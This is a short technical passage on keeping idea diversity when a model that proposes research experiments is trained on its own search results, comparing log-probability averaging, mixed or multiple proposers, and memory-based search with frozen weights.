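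If training has reduced a family's probability from 0.20 to 0.0001, averaging the log-probabilities of the original and trained models raises it to only about 0.005, or less than one proposal in a batch of 128. Letting the original model write half of the proposals would raise it to 0.10, or about 13 proposals. The group would need to store both models, and half of its proposals would come from the weaker original model.

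Training several proposers, like running separate populations, can preserve directions that any single one would lose by chance, but each gets fewer experiments. If four proposers share 128 tests, each gets 32, and a proposer that picks a direction with probability 0.05 will miss it in 19 percent of rounds. Proposers that start from the same model may still converge if one direction scores clearly better, so assigning each a different family keeps them apart more reliably. The group then has to decide how many tests to give a weak family.

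Finally, a system can store search results in memory instead of training the proposer on them. This keeps any narrowing reversible, but the model never gets better at proposing ideas, and it can use only as much history as fits in its prompt. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran OpenEvolve, which leaves the weights fixed, the prompts grew so long that many of the model's responses were cut off.
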